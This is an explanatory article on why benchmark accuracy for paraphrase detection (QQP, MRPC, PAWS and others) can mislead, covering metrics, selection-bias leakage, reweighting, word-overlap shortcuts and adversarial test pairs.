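# Why benchmark accuracy on paraphrase detection can fail to predict reliability in use, and how to match the evaluation to the task

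## Paraphrase detection, its uses and its usual scores

Paraphrase detection, also called paraphrase identification, is the natural language processing task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A program usually computes a score for the pair, then returns yes if the score is above a threshold and no otherwise. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning, regardless of their words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" qualify even though they share no words.

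Pairs from real data range from easy to doubtful. Quora, the question-and-answer website, illustrated what it meant by a duplicate with two questions that plainly mean the same thing. One asks for the most populous US state, and the other asks which state more people live in than any other. In the copy of Quora's data hosted on Hugging Face, "Why are transition metals good catalysts?" and "Why are transition metals used as catalysts?" are also labelled as duplicates, though a chemist might doubt that they are equivalent. A question about how to study Marathi literature for an Indian civil-service exam and one about notes on Kannada literature for the same exam are labelled as not duplicates. Pairs that people have labelled as paraphrases or duplicates are called positive pairs, and those labelled as not are called negative pairs.

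Several kinds of software depend on this decision. Quora wants a single page for each logically distinct question, so that readers find all the answers in one place and writers reach everyone who asked. Software projects receive duplicate bug reports when several users run into the same defect. *Learning Software Bug Reports* (2025) describes detection systems that compare each new report with existing ones by text and metadata, which saves developers from handling the same defect twice. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2020) describes another use, in which a question-answering system looks for a stored question that paraphrases the new one and returns its saved answer. Semantic caches work similarly, answering a new query with the saved answer to an earlier query judged similar enough.

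Finally, plagiarism checkers look for reworded passages. Wahle reports that trained models reached 89.6% accuracy on plagiarism from Wikipedia, compared with 78.4% for people. On plagiarism from scientific papers, the models' accuracy was 23 points lower, at 66.5%, compared with 55.7% for people.

In most of these uses, a program searches a collection for a match to a given text, whereas the usual tests present one pair of texts at a time.

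### Three benchmarks

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed, labelled test sets with a standard metric. Much of the work on paraphrase detection relies on three of them.

Quora released the first, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in 2017. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "quora"* lists 404,290 pairs of questions, each labeled as duplicate or not. According to Quora's note on the release, its first sampling method returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added negative pairs, some of them "related questions" on similar topics with different meanings. It also removed some questions, such as those with extremely long details, and warned users not to treat the dataset's questions as representative of those on the site.

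In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) describe how they built the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) by filtering 13.1 million sentence pairs. The pairs came from clusters of online news articles on the same topic, collected over two years. They kept only articles whose authors they could identify. Both sentences of a pair had to have between 5 and 40 words, be of similar length and share at least three words, but their vocabularies had to differ by at least eight insertions or deletions. This left 49,375 pairs, from which a classifier using features such as shared words and synonyms picked 20,574 as likely paraphrases. Dolan and Brockett set the classifier to accept too many pairs because they also wanted near misses in the corpus. They then drew 5,801 of the selected pairs at random. Two judges decided whether the sentences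 of each pair were "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The judges agreed on 84% of pairs on average, and 3,900 pairs, or 67%, were judged equivalent.

The standard for "equivalent" was loose. For example, "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor" counts as a paraphrase of a sentence that also describes Prince as Weill's longtime confidant. Dolan and Brockett explain that a stricter rule would have left them little except sentences that were practically identical as strings, though how strict the rule should be is disputed.

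Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*, wanted pairs that no classifier had preselected. They followed 22 English-language news accounts on Twitter, collected tweets that shared a link, and removed retweets and near copies. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compared an original sentence with ten candidates and selected those with the same meaning. Each label was the majority vote of six workers. The resulting Twitter URL corpus has 51,524 pairs. For "Samsung halts production of its Galaxy Note 7 as battery problems linger", the positives include a tweet that Samsung had "temporarily suspended production". The negatives include a joke about the same news, "if we don't build it, it won't explode."

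### Three kinds of model

A bag-of-words model compares which words two sentences contain and ignores the rest of their structure. The versions that matter here also take in pairs of neighbouring words. Each sentence becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the model computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If the numbers are plain counts, the cosine is 1 for sentences with the same words and word pairs in the same proportions, and 0 for sentences that share none. The model labels a pair a paraphrase if the cosine is above 0.5. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) illustrates the weakness with "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The two phrases have the same six words, and two of the five neighbouring word pairs in each, "flights from" and "New York", occur in both. They therefore share 8 of their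 11 features, which gives a cosine of 8/11, or about 0.73. The model would accept the pair even though the flights go in opposite directions. Trained versions learn a number for each word and word pair instead of using counts, but they still do not represent the sentence as a whole.

A cross-encoder takes both sentences together as one input and outputs one score. The standard example is BERT, a neural network that Google researchers published in 2018 after training it on more than three billion words of text. To use it for paraphrases, researchers fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled pairs. They feed in the two sentences with a separator between them, so the network can relate any word of the first to any word of the second before its last layer produces the score.

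Running BERT on every pair takes a lot of computation, because the work done on one pair can't be reused for the next. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the most similar pair among n = 10,000 sentences requires n(n − 1)/2 = 49,995,000 runs of BERT, which took about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. The paper also estimates that checking one new question against Quora's 40 million existing questions would take over 50 hours.

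Their remedy was a bi-encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector separately and compares the vectors. It runs only once per sentence, so the same 10,000 sentences take about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors by cosine similarity takes another hundredth of a second. The bi-encoder is somewhat less accurate, by an amount that depends on the material. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, and measured how well the models' ranking of the pairs agreed with people's, with 100 for perfect agreement. When training covered all three topics, the large cross-encoder scored 76.4 and the large bi-encoder 75.9. On a topic left out of training, the cross-encoder scored 60.3 and the bi-encoder 53.1. A benchmark score may therefore come from a cross-encoder that is too slow to run on every pair in a large search.

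### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose that a model judges 100 pairs, of which 30 are paraphrases, with these invented results:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Not a paraphrase | 5 | 65 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model judges correctly, here (20 + 65)/100 = 85%. Precision is the share of the pairs the model accepts that are truly positive, 20/25 = 80%. Recall is the share of the truly positive pairs that the model accepts, 20/30 = 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

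F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This model's F1 is about 73%. (Papers often multiply F1 by 100 and leave out the percent sign.) The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is, so a model cannot get a high F1 from high precision alone. Lan and colleagues used the same measures to check their labels. An expert independently labelled 300 of their pairs, and the workers' majority vote, measured against the expert's labels, had a precision of 87.1%, a recall of 78.7% and an F1 of 82.7.

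The 65 correct rejections in the table raise accuracy but don't affect F1. If the model also correctly rejected 900 obviously unrelated pairs, accuracy would rise to 98.5% while F1 stayed at 73%. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of positive and negative pairs. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English-language tasks, including MRPC and QQP, into one suite. It reported both accuracy and F1 for those two because 68% of MRPC's pairs are positive and 63% of QQP's are negative.

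### What the models score, and against what

In 2020, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller standard version of BERT on each of the three datasets and trained a bag-of-words model for comparison. The last column below gives the accuracy of a program that always returns the more common answer.

| Test set | BERT: accuracy (%) / F1 | Bag-of-words: accuracy (%) / F1 | Constant answer: accuracy (%) |
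|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 90.1 / 86.7 | 64.8 / 51.6 | about 63 (always no) |
| MRPC | 83.7 / 88.0 | 68.1 / 79.5 | 66.5 (always yes) |
| Twitter URL | 90.0 / 76.8 | 84.3 / 50.4 | about 80.5 (always no) |

The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, lists 1,725 test pairs for MRPC, of which 1,147 are positive. A program that always answers "paraphrase" is therefore right on 1,147/1,725 = 66.5% of them. Its precision is also 66.5% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.665 / 1.665, or about 79.9. The bag-of-words model's F1 was slightly lower, at 79.5, so by that measure it gained nothing from looking at the words. BERT's 88.0 is a real improvement, but it is eight points higher than the F1 of a program that ignores the sentences, and a reader can't tell that from the 88 alone.

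BERT's accuracy is 90% on both QQP and the Twitter corpus. That is about 27 points better than always giving the more common answer on QQP, but less than 10 points better on Twitter, where only about a fifth of the test pairs are paraphrases.

The QQP baseline was almost certainly too weak. The year before, Zhang and colleagues had trained a bag-of-words model of the same design, with single words, word pairs and the same threshold of 0.5. Although that model captures very little word order, it scored 83.2% on QQP, against 90.5% for their BERT. Wang and colleagues got 79.1% on QQP, and 73.4% on MRPC, with a classifier given only the average of each sentence's word vectors. Most of the 25-point gap in the 2020 results therefore probably comes from a badly trained bag-of-words model, and 7 points is a better estimate of what BERT adds on QQP.

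People can score lower than some models on these datasets. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave online workers short instructions and 20 practice examples, then collected five judgments on each of 500 test pairs per dataset. The majority vote matched 80.4% of the labels on QQP and 80.8% on MRPC, while the larger version of BERT scored 89.3% and 85.4%.

BERT may not have understood the sentences better than the workers did. Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write concise instructions that fitted the QQP labels, whereas BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs to learn from. When they limited its training to 500 examples, its score fell to 75.4% on QQP and 74.0% on MRPC, below the workers on both. Part of a high score therefore seems to come from learning how one dataset was labelled, and that part doesn't help in an application that judges paraphrases differently.

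QQP and MRPC are still used to test models newer than BERT. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, a faster successor to BERT, and tested it on *GLUE*. The paper acknowledges that critics often call the suite saturated, meaning that the best models leave too little room for improvement, but uses it because it remains a common test for smaller models of this type. *NeoBERT* (2025) lists QQP scores of 92.1% and 92.7% for the two sizes of ModernBERT, and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports results on both QQP and MRPC.

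Someone who has to merge duplicate questions or reuse stored answers will find a benchmark score such as 90% or 92% next to a model's name. The deployed task is the decision that a working system makes using the model's output. Its texts and its share of true matches will differ from the benchmark's, and one kind of error will do more harm than the other. What would have to be true for the benchmark score to predict how well that system works?

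## How the choice of sentence pairs gives away the answer

A benchmark score can predict performance in use only if the model got it by comparing meanings. A model can also gain points by using patterns in how the dataset's builders chose the sentence pairs. These patterns, called selection bias, won't appear in the pairs a deployed system receives.

### Why builders choose their pairs

Drawing pairs at random would avoid selection bias, but random pairs are almost never paraphrases. Suppose a site has 10,000 questions, each with exactly one duplicate among the others. The questions form 49,995,000 possible pairs, and 5,000 are duplicates, about one in 10,000. Someone who paid people to label 10,000 random pairs could expect to find only one duplicate pair.

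Random pairs are also too easy as negatives, since most are about different subjects. *HELEA* (2026) examined this problem in entity alignment, the task of finding records in two databases that describe the same thing. Simple string matching handled 82.5% of the queries on a benchmark with random negatives, with almost no false matches, so the benchmark made string matching look much better than it is.

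Builders therefore look for likely duplicates and for negatives that resemble them, often in separate steps. Quora did so for QQP when it added "related questions" and other negatives mentioned in its release note. Other builders have disclosed even less. *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms* (2023) concluded that the builders of five benchmarks for matching database records had apparently added or removed arbitrary numbers of negative pairs without documenting it.

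### Three features that ignore the text

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind *PAWS*, measured the clues to the label that the choice of pairs leaves in a dataset, in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*. For each pair, they counted three things: how often the first sentence occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other sentences are paired with both. They called these counts leakage features because they help predict the label even though they have nothing to do with what the sentences mean.

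A small example from the paper has six sentences and the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4 and 2–6. For the pair 1–2, sentence 1 occurs three times, sentence 2 occurs four times, and only sentence 3 is paired with both. For the pair 1–5, sentence 1 occurs three times, sentence 5 occurs once, and no sentence is paired with both.

In QQP, pairs of questions that both occur often tend to be duplicates, while pairs of one frequent and one rare question are usually negatives. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect that the "related questions" caused this pattern, because a question that Quora added only to make a negative may occur just once or twice. They didn't know enough about Quora's procedure to confirm it. Some questions do occur far more often than others. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) reports that about a quarter of QQP's distinct questions recur, one of them 391 times.

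Competitors in a 2017 contest on the QQP data, hosted by the machine-learning contest website Kaggle, had already noticed this. Features built from the network of pairs improved most models significantly, and shubh24 (2017), an entrant who blogged about it, recalls heated arguments over whether people should share these "magic features" to make the contest fairer. Many of the top entries also used transitivity, the rule that if question A duplicates B and B duplicates C, then A probably duplicates C.

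To find out how common the problem was, Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a classifier on only the three leakage features and tested it on six datasets. Two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, test natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SICK contains sentence pairs rated for how closely they are related, and ByteDance contains pairs from a contest on detecting fake news. The table compares the classifier with one that uses 15 simple text features, such as the share of words the two sentences have in common, and with neural networks that take the sentences themselves as input. The researchers ran the networks for SICK and ByteDance themselves and took the other four results from earlier papers.

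| Accuracy (%) | Most common answer | Leakage features | Simple text features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 50.0 | 79.6 | 68.2 | 82.6 |
| ByteDance | 68.6 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 86.5 |
| SICK (relatedness) | 50.3 | 55.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| SNLI | 33.7 | 36.6 | 47.7 | 77.6 |
| MRPC | 66.5 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 35.6 | 32.1 | 44.9 | 66.9 |

The QQP test set used here is a balanced selection of 10,000 pairs, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, compared with 63% on the full data. Counting occurrences scores 79.6%, only three points below the network that reads both questions. Most of that accuracy comes from the number of sentences paired with both questions, which scores 79.7% by itself.

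MRPC is almost unaffected, with a gain of three or four pairs out of 1,725 over always giving the same answer. One likely reason is that Dolan and Brockett passed all their candidate pairs through the same filters before people labeled them, so positives and negatives were selected in the same way. MRPC is also small, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out, so a classifier has less to learn from.

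Two methods can reach similar scores by different means, so the QQP result doesn't prove that the neural network relied on the same pattern. To test this separately, Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a bi-encoder on QQP and gave it 517,970 pairs, each made up of a question from the training data and an exact copy of it. The network still rejected about one in ten of these duplicates, and it tended to give lower scores to questions that had occurred only once in QQP. It was not given these counts, so it must have learned from the training text which questions were likely to be in positive pairs. The effect could be weaker on new questions, because the network had been trained on the ones in this test.

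### Weighting the pairs to remove the leak

Zhang, Bai and colleagues proposed correcting both training and testing by weighting each pair. They imagine a larger population of pairs in which the leakage features don't predict the label, and a dataset builder who draws pairs from it. For each draw, the builder wants either a positive or a negative, and keeps the pair only if it has that label.

Let Y be the label of a pair (1 for positive, 0 for negative), X its text and L its leakage features, and let S be 1 if the builder wants a positive and 0 otherwise. The method needs two assumptions:

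P(Y | L) = P(Y)

P(S | X, Y, L) = P(S | L)

Under the first, the share of positives in the population is the same whatever values the leakage features take. Under the second, what the builder wants depends only on those features, so once they are known, the text and the label give no further information about it.

Now take all the pairs with one particular feature value, l. Let p be the share of positives in the population, and let q be the probability that the builder wants a positive when the features equal l. A fraction pq of these pairs are positives that the builder keeps, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − q) are negatives that the builder keeps. The share of positives among the kept pairs is therefore

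r = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The dataset gives an estimate of r, while q is unknown. Solving for q gives

q = (1 − p)r / ((1 − p)r + p(1 − r))

Each pair is weighted by the number of pairs it represents in the population. A positive with these features had a probability q of getting into the dataset, so its weight is 1/q. The weight of a negative is 1/(1 − q).

Suppose the population is balanced, so p = 0.5, and 90% of the pairs with a given feature value are positive, so q = 0.9. Each positive then gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and each negative a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Out of 100 such pairs, the 90 positives have a total weight of 90 × 1.11 ≈ 100, and the 10 negatives have a total weight of 10 × 10 = 100. A program that accepts all of these pairs because of their feature value has an accuracy of 90% before weighting and 50% after.

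The user has to supply p. With p = 0.37, the share of positives in all of QQP, the same 90% would give weights of about 1.07 and 16.3, and positives would make up 37% of the weighted total. If both assumptions hold and the estimates of q are right, the weighted accuracy on the dataset equals, on average, the accuracy on the imagined population. The same is true of any other error measure that averages over pairs. The proof multiplies each kept pair's probability of selection by its inverse. It fails if some pairs have zero probability of selection, because those pairs never appear in the dataset and so can't be weighted.

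On QQP, Zhang, Bai and colleagues estimated r with a classifier trained on other pairs to predict each pair's label from its leakage features. They chose p so that the weighting did not change the overall balance of positives and negatives. They then trained one network without the weights and a "debiased" one with them, scored both networks with and without the weights, and averaged the results over ten runs.

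| Accuracy on QQP (%) | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Leakage features only | 79.6 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary network | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| Debiased network | 82.9 | 80.1 |

The leakage classifier loses nearly all of its advantage. The ordinary network's accuracy drops by about five points, so most of it doesn't depend on the leak, but the drop is enough to change which network scores higher. Someone choosing between the networks by their usual QQP scores would pick the one that relies more on the selection pattern.

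The debiased network would probably do well on a test that uses the weights it trained with, so results on other data matter more. It scored 92.6% on the questions paired with themselves, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network. On SICK it scored 66.1% against 65.0%, and on MRPC 56.8% against 51.9%.

Both MRPC scores are poor. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested on the whole corpus, where always answering yes would have scored 67.2%, and both networks scored at least ten points lower. The gain of nearly five points may not reflect a better grasp of meaning. MRPC is mostly positive and the self-paired questions are all positive, so a network would improve on both by answering yes more often. Keeping the balance of labels fixed in training should have limited this, but accuracy alone isn't enough to rule it out. On SICK, which is roughly balanced and so less open to this objection, the gain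 was only 1.1 points. The experiment shows that the leak distorts scores on QQP, but it is weaker evidence that removing the leak produces a model that is reliable elsewhere.

### What weighting can't repair

The weights on QQP ranged from 0.51 to 4,953, with an average of 1. In a test set of 10,000 otherwise average pairs, the pair with the largest weight would determine about a third of the score. Such large weights are also the least reliable, because a classifier can easily estimate a probability of selection as 0.001 instead of 0.002, which doubles the weight from 500 to 1,000. Zhang, Bai and colleagues give this error as the reason the leakage features still score a little above the constant answer after weighting.

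The target population is also assumed, not sampled, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how well their assumptions fit QQP or how this population relates to real use. The two may differ, because on a real question site a popular question probably does have more duplicates than an obscure one. How often a question comes up could therefore be legitimate evidence, which the weights would remove along with the bias from Quora's sampling.

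A more basic limit is that weights can only change how much the existing pairs count. If QQP has few or no pairs of a certain kind, such as questions with the same words in a different order, no weight can show how a model handles them. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, makes the general point that a fixed rule which excludes some cases with certainty puts them beyond the reach of any reweighting. When a metric is an average over cases, the difference between two models on everything of interest is

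D = (1 − W) × D(kept) + W × D(excluded)

where W is the excluded share. Suppose that model A leads model B by two points on a benchmark, and that 99% of the pairs a system will meet are of kinds the benchmark left out. If B leads by just over 0.02 points on those, it is better overall.

Li tested whether excluding entries from a benchmark changes which model scores higher, using a benchmark for predicting missing links in WordNet, a database of word meanings. When the excluded entries were restored, only one of 15 comparisons between models reversed, and it did so on one metric but not on another. Checking whether exclusion affects the ranking on a paraphrase benchmark requires collecting labelled pairs of the missing kinds, or scoring the models on every possible pair in a collection.

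Builders can also prevent counts from giving away the answer when they choose the negatives. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) tested this on predicting which websites link to each other. It measured AUC, the probability that a method scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With random negatives, a formula that used only each site's number of links had an AUC of 0.976. When the negatives were chosen to roughly match the positives in number of links, its AUC fell to 0.550. A builder of a paraphrase dataset could likewise match negatives to positives by how often their sentences occur, which would avoid the need for weights in the thousands.

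### Obvious and non-obvious pairs

Matching the counts would still leave clues in the text. Positive pairs tend to share more words than negative ones, so a model can classify many pairs correctly by checking the overlap. Peinelt, Liakata and Nguyen (2019), in *Aiming beyond the Obvious*, proposed separate scores for the pairs where this works and the pairs where it doesn't.

They measured how much the words of two texts differ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. They then split each dataset at its median. Combined with the labels, this gives four groups, for which they offer these examples from QQP:

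| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Obvious: "what's the origin of the word o'clock?" and the same with "what is" | Non-obvious: "which is the best way to learn coding?" and "how do you learn to program?" |
| Negative | Non-obvious: "what is meant by 'e' in mathematics?" and "what is meant by mathematics?" | Obvious: a question about careers in biotechnology and one about tenderizing beef |

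By their counts, 66% of the pairs in QQP and 65% of those in MRPC are obvious. A program that accepts every pair on the similar side of the median and rejects the others would therefore get those same scores. Always giving the more common answer scores 63% on QQP and 67% on MRPC, so the median rule gains little or nothing by itself. But a trained model can use overlap more effectively, and its overall score doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from overlap.

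Peinelt and colleagues had no model predictions for QQP or MRPC, so they applied the split to entries from the 2017 SemEval competition. One of its tasks was to find which of ten posts from the forum Qatar Living asked the same thing as a new question. The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, for four of the entries.

| System | All pairs | Obvious pairs | Non-obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBow | 42.4 | 60.4 | 19.8 |
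| KeLP | 50.6 | 74.6 | 19.9 |
| Talla | 42.6 | 54.8 | 24.7 |
| LearningToQuestion | 31.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 |

SimBow came first in the official ranking, but KeLP had the highest F1 overall and Talla had the highest on non-obvious pairs. LearningToQuestion accepted every pair, which makes it a useful baseline. KeLP beat it by 36 points on the obvious pairs but by less than half a point on the non-obvious ones.

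The gap between the two F1 columns exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Even a system that accepted every pair would score 38.3 on the obvious pairs and 19.5 on the non-obvious ones, purely because the non-obvious group has a smaller share of positives. KeLP's success rates within each label are a fairer comparison, and they still show it doing worse on the non-obvious pairs. It rejected 83% of the obvious negatives but only 43% of the non-obvious ones, and it found 92% of the obvious positives and 63% of the non-obvious ones.

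Some of the non-obvious pairs may have no clear answer. When Peinelt and colleagues labelled 100 random QQP pairs, their agreement was 0.64 on obvious positives and 0.39 on obvious negatives, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On both non-obvious groups it was 0.09. A model's low score on these pairs may therefore partly reflect doubtful labels.

The idea is still in use. *MahaParaphrase* (2025), a corpus of 8,000 Marathi sentence pairs, sorts them into five levels by word overlap and closeness of meaning.

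### Shortcuts in newer datasets

Word overlap can also mislead in the opposite direction. For *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) wrote instructions along with faithful rewrites and reversals of them. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, an instruction and its reversal shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, compared with about 6% for an instruction and its faithful rewrite.

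Frias then ran nine configurations of bi-encoders on two tasks. When the test contained only reversals with similar words and rewrites with different words, the AUC was 0 in 13 of the 18 results. In those 13, the model scored every reversal as closer in meaning than every rewrite. Frias also built a balanced test with equal numbers of all four combinations of label and overlap, much like the four groups of Peinelt and colleagues, and there the same models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.82. The balanced set has only 80 pairs in total, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the models looked much worse than guessing on the first test, while the best of them looked fairly good on the balanced one.

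Other audits check whether a model can find the answer without seeing the whole question. For natural language inference, researchers train a classifier on just one sentence of each pair. It should do no better than guessing, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which it was right about 67% of the time on SNLI. The paper also examines 14 benchmarks using six even simpler features, including the number of negations and words. These features gave an AUC of 0.59 on SNLI, 0.64 on MultiNLI and 0.97 on HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers. The HaluEval QA figure was high mainly because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

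Their remedy is to delete the pairs that contribute most to the shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.53 and left 476 of the 790 pairs. Deleting pairs avoids extreme weights but loses data, and like weighting, it can't add missing kinds of pairs.

Some builders now run such checks before release. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes rules for editing a true statement into a contradiction for a new Hebrew inference benchmark. The builders dropped six of the rules, including one that negated the verb, because a classifier could spot the contradictions from one sentence of the pair. On *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a dataset in two language varieties from Cameroon, models that read both sentences did better than single-sentence models in six of 12 comparisons and worse in the other six, and none of the differences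 was statistically significant. The test set of 114 items may have been too small to reveal a modest advantage, but the builders had no evidence that their models were comparing the sentences at all.

Language models now write many of the pairs, and the way they write can become a shortcut. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a model must find a restatement of a given maths problem among 117,088 documents. A language model had written all the restatements from a fixed prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained one copy of a bi-encoder on pairs that a different language model wrote from nearly the same prompt, and another on the same number of pairs that algebra software had verified. The table shows how often each copy and the untrained original ranked the right document first.

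| Right document first (%) | Untrained | Algebra-verified pairs | Pairs from the benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, easy level | 8.3 | 17.1 | 62.4 |
| Real duplicates in two languages | 84.7 | 56.5 | 66.3 |
| Real duplicates in one language | 62.4 | 51.3 | 46.3 |

The real duplicates are competition problems that appeared in more than one printed source. Training on pairs made like the benchmark's raised the benchmark score by 54 points but lowered the score on real duplicates by 16 to 18 points. The training was all in English, which may explain part of the loss across languages but not the loss within one language, which was measured on only 125 problems. Habibullah and colleagues attribute only about one point of the 45-point gap between the two trained models to copied test items. At least half of the gap came from training on text written by a language model, even when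 the prompt used to generate it was unrelated to the benchmark's.

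## Accuracy on adversarial and unfamiliar pairs

A model that relies on a shortcut can score well when its test pairs come from the same dataset as its training pairs. To expose shortcuts, researchers build adversarial pairs, on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. They also test models on datasets that different people collected using different methods.

### Same words, different meaning

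QQP barely tests word order. Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 pairs in it whose questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model can therefore do well on QQP by treating questions with the same words as paraphrases. PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) consists of pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

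To make such a pair, a program takes a real sentence and labels each word with its part of speech, and each name as a person, place or organisation. It then rebuilds the sentence from left to right, filling each position with a word from the sentence that has the right label. "Bad" and "good" can trade places because both are adjectives. A language model scores how natural each possible result sounds, and the program keeps the best one that differs from the original, unless it sounds much less natural than the original. About 3% of candidates passed this stage.

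Reviewers then read only the new sentence from each of 16,280 pairs made from Quora questions, correcting 3,626 and rejecting 1,955. Five annotators judged each remaining pair, and Zhang and colleagues kept the 12,665 pairs on which at least four agreed. Even before this last step, individual judgments matched the majority 92% of the time, so doubtful labels are a smaller problem here than among the non-obvious QQP pairs that Peinelt and colleagues examined.

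Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so it yields too few positives. For sentences from Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues added positives by back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into German and back. This turned "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" into "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". They kept versions with nearly the same words as the original, and annotators judged 95% of these to be paraphrases. The translation software handled Quora questions poorly, so the Quora part of PAWS has only swapped pairs. In that part, 31% of pairs are positive, compared with 44% in the Wikipedia part.

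### What an accuracy of 33% means

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on QQP and tested them on 677 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. They then added about 12,000 other PAWS pairs to the training data and tested again. In the table, BiLSTM is an older type of neural network that reads each sentence word by word in both directions, and DIIN is a small network that compares words and phrases across the two sentences.

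| Accuracy (%) | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | PAWS, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

The extra training left BERT's accuracy on QQP at 90.5%. So two versions of BERT can have the same QQP score even though one gets a third of the PAWS pairs right and the other gets 85%.

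The 2020 replication by Chen and colleagues helps to explain BERT's accuracy of 33%, which looks worse than guessing. Their bag-of-words model had an accuracy of 28.2% and an F1 of 44.0 on the same PAWS pairs. If 28.2% of the pairs are positive, a program that always answers yes gets the same accuracy and, calculated as for MRPC, the same F1 (2 × 0.282 / 1.282 = 0.440). So the bag-of-words model did no better than such a program, and one that always answers no would have had an accuracy of 71.8%.

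BERT did little better in the replication, with an accuracy of 32.9% and an F1 of 42.7. Given 191 positives among the 677 pairs, only one set of counts fits both figures:

| | BERT accepts | BERT rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 169 | 22 | 191 |
| Not a paraphrase | 432 | 54 | 486 |

BERT labeled 88.5% of the paraphrases and 88.9% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases, so its labels did not help distinguish the two. Its accuracy was low because most of the pairs were non-paraphrases.

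Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Zhang and colleagues also report average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. BERT scored 35.1% on these pairs, compared with about 28% for a random ranking. After training on PAWS pairs, it scored 83.1%.

In the last column of the first table, BERT's 85.0% is 13 points above the 71.8% baseline of always answering no. BiLSTM's 57.6% is still below that baseline, despite a gain of 23 points. The bag-of-words model, which captures very little word order, learned almost nothing. On the Wikipedia part of PAWS, a network that matches words across the two sentences but ignores their order scored 57.1%, when always answering no would have scored about 55%. It reached 68.6% once Zhang and colleagues added a component that processes the words in order.

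### Larger models and another language

Later papers also report a large drop in accuracy from QQP to PAWS. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports 91.3% for BERT on QQP and 32.2% on PAWS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT for longer than usual and got 36.1% on PAWS. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on ten times as much text, reached 42.6%. Both scores are far below the 71.8% that a model would get by always answering "no", and the gains could come from answering "no" more often.

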